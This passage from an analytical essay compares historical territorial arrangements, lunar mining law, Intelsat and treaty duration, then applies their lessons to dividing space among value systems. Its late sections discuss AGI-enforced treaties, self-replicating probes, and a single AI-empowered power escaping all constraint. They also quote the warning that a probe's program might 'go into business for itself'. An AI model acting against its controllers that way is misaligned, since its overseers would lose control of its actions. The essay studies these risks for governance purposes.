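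Opponents feared that common heritage would mean the same thing for the Moon as it then seemed to mean for the seabed. Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) describes worries that governments would lose sovereignty and that an international body would tax mining profits to benefit poorer countries. It attributes much of this fear to the unfinished mining regime. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010), who defend ratification, argue that most of the criticism is unjustified and that almost all of it concerns common heritage.

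The defenders are right that the text contains no tax. But the critics were being asked to accept a principle before knowing what it would require, and their suspicion was reasonable given that other negotiators were then drafting the seabed rules of 1982. The campaign is also only part of the explanation, because the Soviet Union did not join either. A country that expected to reach the Moon's resources first had little to gain from promising to share them.

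The Moon Agreement took effect in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify it. *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) reports that it had only 18 parties by January 2018. None of them launched its own astronauts or planned to. In April 2020 President Trump signed an executive order that rejected the Agreement and the idea of space as a "global commons". The order required American diplomats to object if anyone treated the Agreement as customary law.

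Saudi Arabia, which had joined the Moon Agreement in 2012, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023 and left a year later, reducing the number of parties to 17. Six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that supports space mining. The timing suggests a connection, but signing did not force Saudi Arabia to leave, since Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, among others, belong to both.

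### National laws

In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell any resources they obtain in space. They must do so in keeping with the country's international obligations, and the law disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Congress had used the same approach in its 1980 seabed law.

Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg and the Emirates have no lunar rockets but hoped to attract companies. Japan granted a licence in 2022 to ispace, a Tokyo company that had agreed to sell lunar soil to NASA. Its two landers crashed on the Moon in 2023 and 2025.

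These laws help with part of the problem. If the ice company is American, an American court will treat the ice in the company's tank as its property, so a buyer can safely pay for it. The company still has no right to the ice in the ground. A Chinese company could land next to it and dig in the same crater, and American law couldn't stop it. The Stimson Center notes that if two countries wanted overlapping sites, there would be no clear legal basis for deciding between them.

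### The Artemis Accords and their safety zones

The United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords in October 2020. The Accords are political commitments, not a treaty, so a government can sign them without asking its parliament to ratify them. Signatories affirm that mining the Moon or an asteroid does not "inherently" break the 1967 treaty's ban on national appropriation. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does count as appropriation.

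The Accords also introduce safety zones. A country working on the Moon would announce the area in which its activities, or an accident, could interfere with someone else's work. Others would notify that country before entering and coordinate with it. The zone's size should suit the activity and change with it, and the zone should end when the activity does. Signatories promise to respect free access to all areas of the Moon.

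Some such arrangement is necessary on the Moon because no air slows the dust that a landing rocket throws up. In November 1969 Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, an earlier American probe, and sandblasted it. A landing that close could ruin a solar power plant or an ice drill.

A safety zone under the Artemis Accords is meant as a precaution, but it can work like a property line. The Accords set no maximum size. Shackleton, a crater at the Moon's south pole that may contain ice, is about 21 kilometres wide and covers roughly 350 square kilometres. A zone with a radius of 10 kilometres, placed in the middle, would cover 314 square kilometres. Zones are temporary, but they last as long as the work does, so a mine could keep one for a century if it operated that long.

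O'Brien argues that exclusion is appropriation under any name, and that the zones therefore violate Article II. He proposes adding a sentence to the Accords requiring countries to share access to the resources inside a zone. His objection would be decisive against a zone that nobody else could enter. It is weaker if visitors are only asked to give notice, because Article IX already requires consultation about harmful interference. Whether the objection holds then depends on what happens when a rival gives notice and the miner tells it not to come.

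Far more governments have accepted this approach than ever joined the Moon Agreement. The Accords had 29 signatories when the Stimson Center wrote about them. They had 76 by late September 2026 (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Vietnam became the 78th in October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). But signing places little burden on a government, and most signatories have no plans to mine anything.

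### China and Russia's Moon base

China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. The Stimson Center wrote of the Accords that "it doesn’t work if only your friends stop at red lights". China is absent partly because a 2011 American law bars NASA from cooperating with Chinese government bodies. Russia still works with NASA on the International Space Station but chose to join China.

In 2021 the two countries announced plans for an International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole, with a basic version by about 2035. More than ten other countries have joined, including Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa. The station is a construction project, without a rival set of principles on who owns lunar ice. Some countries, including Thailand and Senegal, have both joined the project and signed the Accords.

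The United States is also planning a base. NASA (2026) quotes its deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, as saying that President Trump has directed the agency to build one and establish "an enduring presence on the lunar surface". Both sides are interested in the same small region because it has ice in dark craters and almost constant sunlight on some nearby ridges. A row of solar panels on the best ridge would keep others off it without any claim of ownership.

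### The UN talks in 2026

The UN's space committee is the only forum that includes all these countries, and its working group on space resources is drafting a set of principles. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, defended ratifying the Moon Agreement in 2010. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) separates the points members broadly agree on from those they do not.

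Members broadly agree on repeating the 1967 treaty's requirements, such as free access, peaceful use and no national appropriation. They also seem to accept that miners should restore a site to its original condition as far as is practical, though a crater that has lost its ice would be hard to restore.

The disputed part covers nearly everything a mining company or a poor country would want to know. One clause, worded much like the Accords, would confirm that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Others would allow temporary safety zones or require miners to avoid exhausting an area's resources. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the extraction clause still lacked common support in the October 2025 draft. Members have even disagreed about what counts as a space resource. A phrase in the July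 draft would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy, but it remains in square brackets, which mark text that members have not accepted.

Sharing the benefits is just as contentious. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports disagreement over how sharing should work and the role of private companies. In February 2026 the United States objected to the term "developing countries" in the committee's documents and preferred "countries in special situations". China and several others insisted on the old term at the committee's next session, according to the Secure World Foundation, which follows the talks. The choice of term matters because a rule that gives special consideration to developing countries has to name them.

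In April 2026 the working group went through the draft one principle at a time. According to the United Nations' *Outer Space*, Freeland told the subcommittee that a consolidated version would follow by early September. The group planned up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, and hoped to reach consensus by 2027.

Even if the members reach agreement, much would remain undecided. The result would be a set of recommendations, and several members want it to state that it creates no legal obligations. A disputed clause lists subjects for later revisions, including ownership of extracted resources, benefit-sharing, the size of safety zones and an international licensing body. If members adopt that clause, they will again have postponed the main questions of 1979, this time without even a vague condition for when to settle them.

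### The ban and the missing mining rules

The five tests give very different results for the ban on sovereignty and for the mining regime that the Moon Agreement promised.

| Test | Outer Space Treaty's ban on sovereignty | Moon Agreement's mining regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the parties comply? | Yes; none has openly claimed a celestial body | They have had little to comply with, because the regime does not exist |
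| Did outsiders respect it? | Yes, but all the major space powers are inside | No; the United States and others made their own rules |
| Did it last? | Since 1967, with no withdrawals | The Agreement has been in force since 1984, with one withdrawal |
| Did it survive once the territory became valuable? | Yes in orbit, untested on the Moon | Untested |
| Could the parties change it by agreed means? | Nobody has amended it | The parties have never called a review conference |

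The ban deserves some credit for the fact that no state owns any part of geostationary orbit, which was valuable by 1976 and still earns countries and companies a great deal of money. This was not a very severe test, because the states that claimed the orbit could not stop anyone from using it, and those that could launch satellites did not need sovereignty to profit from them. A satellite operator needs a position and a radio frequency, and the telecommunication union provides both.

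Lunar ice could work in the same way if governments agreed on how to allocate mining sites. A company could then make money without its government owning the crater, and that government would lose very little from the ban on sovereignty. Without such an agreement, a government that wants to protect an expensive mine has to rely on a safety zone that its rivals may not recognise. It would then have a reason to enlarge the zone, and eventually perhaps to give the year's notice required to withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty.

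The Outer Space Treaty is also partly why there are no mining rules. It regulates private companies, weapons and the return of stranded astronauts in some detail, but it leaves the question of resources open and does not require anyone to return to it. This omission probably helped in 1967, when a dispute over mines that did not exist could have delayed a ban that both superpowers wanted. The Moon Agreement was an attempt to fill the gap, but by then the countries most likely to mine could do better by not joining.

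## Why did some arrangements last and others fail?

The table scores eight arrangements on the five tests. The two slavery lines count as divisions here, although they divided the rules on slavery rather than the land itself.

| Arrangement | Type | Did the parties comply? | Did outsiders respect it? | Did it last? | Did it survive once the territory was valuable? | Could the parties change it? | What ended or strained it |
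| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tordesillas line | Division | Partly | No | 1494–1750 | No | Yes | Cloves, poor measurement, settlers who crossed it |
| Ban on slavery north of the Ohio | Division | Mostly | Untested | 1787–1848, when the last of five free states joined the Union | Yes | Never changed | Slavery lingered in Illinois |
| Missouri line | Division | Yes, until its repeal | Untested | 1820–1854 | No | Yes, by a simple majority | Demand for land north of it |
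| Popular sovereignty in Kansas | Deferral without a freeze | No | Untested | 1854–1861 | No | No | Illegal votes and violence |
| Antarctic freeze | Freeze | Mostly | Yes | Since 1961 | Untested on land | Yes, by adding a mining ban | Vetoes, oil surveys, krill |
| Seabed regime | Common heritage | Mostly | No | Since 1994 | Untested | Yes, in 1994 | Missing mining rules, American licensing |
| Outer Space Treaty's ban on sovereignty | Non-appropriation | Yes | Yes | Since 1967 | Yes in orbit, untested on the Moon | Never tried | Disagreement over mining |
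| Moon Agreement's mining regime | Deferral with a trigger | Little to comply with | No | Unfinished since 1984 | Untested | Never tried | No date, and the space powers stayed out |

Three arrangements failed in places that people wanted at the time. Most of the arrangements still in force cover places where nobody has yet made money from mining. An obvious explanation is that arrangements last as long as the territory is not worth taking.

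### Value and membership

The Missouri line best fits the explanation that arrangements last while few people want the territory. It caused little conflict while few settlers wanted the land to its north, and Congress repealed it once many did. Antarctica is weaker evidence because drilling there has been too expensive ever since the claims were frozen, so nobody has seen whether the freeze would survive if drilling became profitable.

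The ban on slavery north of the Ohio fits this pattern worst, because it held even after settlers filled the land. One reason may be that the ban kept most slaveholders away, so few of the later voters wanted to repeal it. In Kansas, by contrast, letting settlers decide on slavery gave both sides a reason to send people. A rule may therefore survive in a valuable place if it attracts settlers who want to keep it.

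An arrangement may also last when every country able to break it has joined. The seabed is the best example, because membership changed there while the territory stayed much the same. Several industrial countries had passed their own mining laws before the 1994 changes led them to join, and the United States is the only country known to accept applications outside the system today.

The Missouri line fits this explanation least well. Both North and South had seats in the Congress that drew the line, and Congress later repealed it. Bringing powerful parties into an agreement protects it from outsiders but does not settle quarrels among its members. It also requires concessions. The industrial countries, for example, joined the seabed regime only after developing countries gave up much of what they had won in 1982.

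### Seeing a breach and finding the boundary

Agreements might also last because violations are easy to see. Antarctica fits this explanation well. The parties promised not to make new territorial claims, and a secret claim is almost worthless, so a government would have to announce a new claim to benefit from it. The mining ban is harder to monitor because a search for oil can look like ordinary science.

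In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) argues that monitoring helps even when a treaty sets no punishment, because a state that sees a breach can respond in kind. Kansas fits this idea worst. The illegal voting was widely known, but the president would not annul the election, and the free-state settlers set up a rival government in response. Seeing a breach seems to help only if someone can respond without making the conflict worse.

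The dispute over the Moluccas is the best evidence that the parties need to be able to measure a boundary. The negotiators at Tordesillas needed a line of longitude, which was partly bad luck, because sailors could already estimate latitude from the height of the sun or the Pole Star and so could have located an east-west line much more accurately.

The Missouri line fits worst with the explanation that clear boundaries help arrangements last. It ran east to west, surveyors could find it, and nobody had to fight over where it was, but it collapsed anyway. The agreement also included all the main parties, and everyone could see a breach. Of the explanations so far, only the rising value of the land explains why the line failed when it did.

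### Borders that people already knew

*The Making of the Territorial Order* (Carter and Goemans, 2011) examines data on the new international borders that resulted from secession, partition or the use of force in the twentieth century. States generally reused earlier administrative frontiers, such as the edges of provinces, instead of drawing borders around nations or along ground that was easy to defend. The reused borders led to fewer territorial disputes, and the disputes that did arise were less likely to become military confrontations.

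One explanation is that an old frontier makes it easier both to reach an agreement and to live with it. Two governments could draw thousands of different lines between them, and each would prefer the one that gave it the most territory. A provincial boundary already on everyone's maps gives them an obvious line to agree on. Afterwards, police, tax collectors and traders on both sides already know where the jurisdictions meet. Borders on old frontiers also seem to become stable faster than other new borders.

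A weakness of the comparison is that governments may keep old frontiers mainly where they already get along. Governments also don't always follow the old lines. When they drew borders in Europe and the Near East after the First World War, they also considered military strategy, economics and ethnicity.

Old borders can cause disputes as well as help settle them. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* finds that territorial claims since 1815 have appeared more often, and sooner, in areas crossed by many different historical borders. The study finds that more fighting in these areas does not explain the pattern, which also holds without the past borders of states that still existed after 1815. Old borders can have both effects because a single one gives both sides the same precedent, but where there were several, each side can cite the one it prefers.

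Borders that reuse an old frontier have the best record, but unsettled territory usually has no old frontier to reuse. The nearest substitute is a feature that everyone already recognises, such as the Ohio River. The Antarctic Peninsula instead has competing lines, because Britain, Argentina and Chile have spent decades mapping their overlapping claims there. If the freeze ended, these maps could be used as precedents in a dispute.

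### Time limits and renegotiation

The last explanation is that arrangements survive when the parties can revise them. The seabed regime supports this best, because most industrial countries joined only after it was revised in 1994. The Missouri line is the strongest counterexample, because it was so easy to change that a majority could abolish it. Revision seems to help more when both sides have to agree to it.

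A formal procedure for revision matters less than one might expect. Spain and Portugal had none and still made new agreements. Governments rewrote the seabed rules without using the Convention's amendment procedure. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty and the Moon Agreement have procedures for calling a review conference but have never used them.

Koremenos has studied how governments plan for change in a much larger sample of 234 agreements, chosen at random from the UN's treaty collection. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problems each agreement had to deal with and a separate group recorded its terms, which made it harder for anyone's expectations about the results to affect both.

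About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, either because later events could greatly change who gained or because nobody really knew how the deal would work in practice. Governments were more likely to put a time limit on these agreements. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) also finds that governments use time limits more when they dislike risk and less when renegotiating is difficult. The figures in Koremenos's book, *The Continent of International Law*, roughly fit this pattern. More than 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

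The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how a time limit can make a deal possible. Its members agreed on export quotas to keep coffee prices up, and a country's quota also determined its voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests did not. Neither side needed to win permanently, because the agreement would expire. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

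Time limits may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without time limits took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had them or were otherwise short-term. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a slightly larger quota is worth $1 million a year to a country, and holding out for it would delay the agreement at a cost of $6 million. In a five-year agreement, the extra quota is worth at most $5 million, so the country should give in. In a permanent agreement, it is worth about $20 million if the country discounts future income at 5% a year, so holding out makes sense.

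Lifespan can therefore be a misleading measure of success. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and treated those that stayed longer on the official list of treaties in force as more durable. Koremenos objects that governments had planned for many of the shorter-lived agreements to end. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive temporary agreements on American farm exports, with different goods and amounts, and the cooperation continued. In the table, the ban north of the Ohio "ended" in a similar sense, because five free states replaced the territory it applied to.

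She also argues that some treaties last because they require little of their parties. Her example is the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but, she thinks, changed American behaviour less than the temporary coffee quotas did. The Outer Space Treaty may have lasted partly for the same reason, since its parties did not have to agree on who may sell lunar ice.

Her statistics mostly show which terms governments choose. Her theory implies that agreements with suitable time limits survive better, and cases such as coffee agreements support this, but her sample tests it less directly.

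None of the eight arrangements in the table has an end date, even though most of their makers knew very little about the territory. Her finding about the difficulty of renegotiation may explain this. Brazil could accept a smaller coffee quota without anyone having to move, but a country that gave back settled land would have to move people or leave them under foreign rule. A known end date would also have given each side a reason to occupy as much land as possible before then.

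### Intelsat's temporary terms

Governments set a timetable for replacing temporary terms when they founded Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat owned satellites rather than territory, but its founders also had to share control of something valuable before they knew how it would develop.

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing an American network on everyone else would have undermined that influence. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or allow them. In August 1964, after about two years, it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada,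 Japan and Australia.

The interim terms gave the United States a great deal of control. Members voted in proportion to their expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60% of the votes. Countries that joined later could have at most 17% between them, so the founders would keep at least 83% of their original shares. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but that minimum fits a starting share of 61% better, since 0.83 × 61 = 50.6 and 0.83 × 60.1 = 49.9. Comsat, a private American company set up under an act of Congress, managed the system.

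However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the United States' votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could then go ahead without Europe if all three agreed.

European governments accepted this because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would put Europe in a better position to bargain later. The agreement, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set out what had to happen:

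1. By 1 January 1969 at the latest, the governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements and include every shade of opinion among its members.
2. Within three months of the report, the United States had to convene a conference.
3. The members would try to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970.
4. The interim terms would continue until the new ones took effect.

The agreement also required the permanent terms to protect existing investments and to let every member help decide general policy.

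The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in February 1969, both on time. Abbott Washburn, an American who later chaired the talks, recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the first head of the American delegation expected to finish in one meeting. The negotiations took 27 months. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the conference agreed on a text in May 1971. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

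The United States lost much of its control. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American government paper, records its earlier proposal to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present", and its negotiators also wanted to rule out regional satellite systems. The outcome was quite different:

| | Interim terms | Permanent terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American share of the votes | About 60%, with a guaranteed majority | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
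| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review whose findings were not binding |

In return, the United States had controlled the decisions it cared about most. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which suited developing countries because the ground stations were cheaper. The telephone company AT&T had planned a different system that would mainly have served rich countries. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

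The fixed dates helped Intelsat complete the change, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the seabed Council also had a date for finishing its mining rules and missed it. One difference is that the Council needs consensus, while two-thirds of the members at Intelsat's final conference could settle a disputed passage, so no single government could block the text.

The interim terms had no expiry date, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to agree to new ones. But any member could leave on three months' notice, and a global network is worth less with fewer countries in it. Membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks, and the new members had little reason to accept American control forever. Washburn credits Comsat's "forward-looking management" with recognising that change was inevitable. He was an American negotiator talking to Comsat's history project,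 so he may be too kind to the company. Still, Comsat had a strong interest in keeping the other members.

The permanent terms lasted until Intelsat's privatisation in 2001. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, among others, uses the case to argue for expiry clauses in new laws and institutions. The case shows that a leading country can accept a smaller role on roughly the terms it promised. However, Intelsat could reduce the American share of the votes without taking away the service Americans already used. A country that had spent nine years building towns on disputed land would find it much harder to accept a smaller share.

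### Eight famous cases

Eight arrangements are too few to distinguish between five explanations. If each explanation either applies or does not, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and the table can cover at most eight of them. The cases are also not independent. Three belong to one country's dispute over slavery, and the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty could copy from the Antarctic Treaty.

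These cases are also a poor sample because they are well known. Historians have little to write about when neighbours divide empty land and never quarrel over it, so the table may make division look less reliable than it is. It also leaves out talks that never produced an agreement, such as those on the 1948 American proposal to run Antarctica jointly.

Four of the eight arrangements are still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last. The Tordesillas line would also have looked like a success in 1519, twenty-five years after the treaty.

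It is even harder to know what would have happened with no agreement. Without the Antarctic Treaty, for example, the shots at Hope Bay could have been followed by more, or the claimants could have lost interest in land that earned them nothing. The tests record what happened under each arrangement without showing how much of it the arrangement caused.

The statistical studies avoid some of these problems. Koremenos sampled agreements at random, and Carter and Goemans did not limit themselves to famous borders. But her sample contains only agreements that governments concluded, and new twentieth-century borders mostly ran through inhabited places. Both studies are therefore only indirect evidence about land that nobody has settled.

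## Do lessons from states apply to a division among values?

Governments made all the arrangements described so far, but space might instead be divided among value systems, meaning moral outlooks together with the people who hold them. Treaties between states are a fairly good guide to the bargaining before such an agreement. They are less useful for predicting what happens afterwards, because AI might make the agreement almost impossible to break, and because nobody has clear authority to sign for a moral outlook.

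### Treaties that AI could enforce

States mostly kept their agreements only while it suited them. Congress repealed the Missouri line once enough of its members wanted to, and any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could:

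1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge of the country, or build all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Restart the original AGI from time to time to check that the working versions, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

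Two countries could enforce a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's police and military AI systems would uphold it. Under an ordinary treaty, a country that expects to become stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength later. But if its whole army consisted of robots that would uphold the treaty, its government could not use them to invade if it later changed its mind.

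Copying also protects the treaty's terms from random errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted over some period, independently of the others. The chance that most copies are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. However, extra copies don't protect against a flaw they all share, such as a mistake in the original training.

The scheme depends on technology that does not exist. Developers cannot yet reliably give an AI system exactly the goals they intend. To verify compliance, inspectors would also need to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle. They would also need to be sure that the other country has no hidden systems. Inspectors in Antarctica have an easier job, because a military base is harder to hide than an altered computer program.

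The AGI would also have to apply old terms to new situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting several copies of the original, giving each the evidence in a different order and letting them discuss the answer. A system that had questioned the Tordesillas negotiators at length could have told later generations which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from. It might not have helped with the Spice Islands, since the negotiators may never have considered the far side of the globe.

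Finnveden and colleagues think that a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, which a society could achieve by giving up progress altogether. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he was less sure, and in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues' later paper gives a much more detailed argument, but it is about what is feasible, and two governments that distrust each other might never agree to hand over their armies.

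If AI enforcement worked, it would make both division and deferral more reliable. It could even keep a freeze in place after someone found valuable minerals, which has not been tested in Antarctica. But a bad division would do much more harm, because the AI would enforce its mistakes too. Spain and Portugal could renegotiate when their line stopped working, and an enforced treaty would need to allow for renegotiation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every kind of change except those its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

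### A single wave of probes

The Portuguese took more than two centuries to spread across the Amazon basin, and the Spanish had many chances to object. Self-copying probes could leave much less time to object or reconsider.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start settling the whole reachable universe. Launchers in the solar system would accelerate probes that carry only the fuel they need to slow down. Each probe would deliver a "replicator" that lands on a planet or asteroid and builds more probes from the material there. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that produces more acorns. They also mention a cautious 1980 design that would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself.

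They expect people to develop the necessary AI and self-copying machines over the next few millennia. For this to happen within decades, AI would have to greatly speed up research.

According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), self-replicating probes could fill the galaxy "rapidly and completely", though this is rapid only by astronomical standards. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's estimate that searching the whole galaxy would take 4 million to 300 million years. The decisions that matter could still come at the start, if nobody can recall the probes or catch up with them.

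A group that launches later may still overtake one that launched earlier. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes that travel at 50%, 80% or 99% of the speed of light, depending on the fuel they brake with. Suppose one group launches probes at 80% of the speed of light, and ten years later a rival launches probes at 99%. The rival arrives first at every star more than about 42 light years away, which includes nearly all of the galaxy. A group would therefore lose little by waiting ten years if it could use the time to build faster probes. Launching first matters much more once nobody can build faster probes, or if the first group to launch can stop everyone else from leaving.

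It may also be possible to settle a star before deciding what to do with it. MacAskill suggests that probes could build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for instructions. Rival groups could then launch probes together and argue about the shares during the journey. Deferral would be safer than it was in Kansas in that the probes would have no views of their own, whereas the settlers who voted on slavery there did. But the probes would have to obey instructions written after launch, and Tipler warned that the program controlling such a probe might be intelligent enough to "go into business for itself".

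### If nobody can capture a settled star

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations, each of which controls a whole galaxy and has the best technology that physics allows. He concludes that a well-prepared defender has a large advantage over all three of the main weapons:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning but cannot change course. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way from Andromeda, so an attacker there sees where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that moves unpredictably will be somewhere else.
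- **Fast projectiles** can steer, but they travel more slowly than light. At 90% of its speed, they would give the defender over 250,000 years of warning if it saw the launch. A small push from a laser would make them miss.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which makes them visible. They also have to carry the fuel for it, a weakness that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) describes. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram replicator from 80% of the speed of light takes a fusion rocket of about 13,600 kilograms. At the same ratio, landing a 500-tonne invasion force would take a rocket of more than 200 million tonnes.

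The defender's advantage is much less certain over short distances. A defender would have only about five months of warning if the same projectile came from a star four light years away, and less than an hour if it came from another planet. Wiblin also notes that planets and the solar collectors around a star are easy to hit because they move predictably. The first shares in any division would probably include such targets in our own solar system.

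If distant settlements are safe, a division of them would be better protected from outsiders than any division on Earth. The Dutch could not have taken the Spice Islands from Portugal under such conditions. But the same safety would protect a group that used its share for something cruel. MacAskill points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Groups could still trade or give away stars, but the starting shares would strongly influence the result.

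This makes the case for deferral stronger than it was for land that people could later win back or exchange. It also makes a failed deferral more harmful, because if groups raced to settle while the decision was pending, as they did in Kansas, nobody could remove the winners afterwards.

### A party that needs no agreement

Most of the treaties between states depended on the strongest party needing something from the others. In 1967 neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, and the United States needed other countries' ground stations for Intelsat.

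MacAskill expects one country or group of allies to become far more powerful than all the others, because AI that improves very quickly could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He adds that the dominant power could also be a company. Finnveden and colleagues explain that others would then have little influence over it, because if its AI systems did all the work it relied on, people who refused to cooperate could not do it much harm.

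Once a leader is powerful enough, nobody can make it keep an agreement. This favours agreeing before anyone knows who the leader will be, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI progress speeds up. The early agreement could either divide the claims or freeze them. Waiting without any agreement looks worst, because it leaves the decision to whoever becomes the leader.

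If a freeze needs a strong central body to run it, that body's leaders could keep extending their own rule. MacAskill describes leaders who secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. If each period were double the last, they would have ruled for 310 years after five periods. Leaving a world government would also be harder than leaving Intelsat, whose members were free to withdraw if they disliked the interim terms.

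### Who signs, and what happens to converts?

Spain made one agreement in 1494 and another in 1750, long after the negotiators of the first had died. A moral outlook has no government to provide that continuity. A church might sign for its members, but no organisation represents everybody who thinks that happy lives matter most. National governments could sign instead, but their citizens disagree about values.

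The parties could avoid this problem by counting individuals, but they would then need a rule for people who change their minds. Suppose 600 people want to fill space with happy lives and 400 want to leave most of it alone, so the groups receive 60% and 40%. Later, 300 people in the first group convert to the second. The second group then creates 1,000 digital people who agree with it. The first group's share now depends on the rule:

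| Rule | Share for happy lives after the conversions | Share after the 1,000 digital people arrive | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each outlook keeps its original share | 60% | 60% | A shrinking group keeps most of the resources |
| Shares follow current membership | 30% | 15% | Each group gains by creating more members |
| Each original person keeps an equal share and can change how it is used | 30% | 30% | Newcomers get nothing unless someone gives it to them |

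If each group's share depended on how many members it had, groups would race to add members, as supporters and opponents of slavery raced to bring voters into Kansas. Unlike the sides in Kansas, they could also create new members. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A cut-off date, like the one the Treaty of Tordesillas set for Columbus's discoveries, would prevent this race, but only by ignoring everyone who came later.

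People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become permanently certain that his religion is true. If a group lost resources whenever a member left, it would have a strong reason to press its members to fix their beliefs in the same way.

AI enforcement would make conversion even harder to handle. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that tries to keep power, obey a population and avoid interfering with that population's beliefs. If the population comes to want a different institution, the existing one must give up one of these aims. An AI guarding a value system's share would face the same choice if most of that system's adherents converted, so the treaty would have to specify whether the share belonged to the value system or to the people who had held it.

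Finnveden and colleagues also note that some people may object to having their values locked in at all. Someone who thinks moral views should always stay open to revision could hardly agree to a permanent division, so permanent shares would tend to favour people who are already certain of their views.

Representation is the best reason to prefer deferral, because the parties to a freeze don't have to decide yet how much each outlook deserves. More reflection might also bring their views closer together. But that convergence requires people to keep changing their minds, and MacAskill worries that moral progress could stop if each generation designed the next to share its values. The groups would also need to agree on who could vote at the end of the freeze, or they would have the same reason to create supporters while they waited.

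### Beings without a seat

Some of the outsiders in earlier divisions could resist. The Guaraní fought the troops who came to remove them, and Dred Scott sued for his freedom. Animals and future people can do neither. An AI system could speak for itself, but its makers might have designed it to accept whatever they gave it. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship could likewise be designed to support it sincerely. Agreement from beings designed this way would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair to them.

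A treaty could also harm the AI systems that enforced it. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing them constantly and often resetting them to earlier versions. They acknowledge that doing this to human minds would be seriously wrong, and that AI systems might also matter morally.

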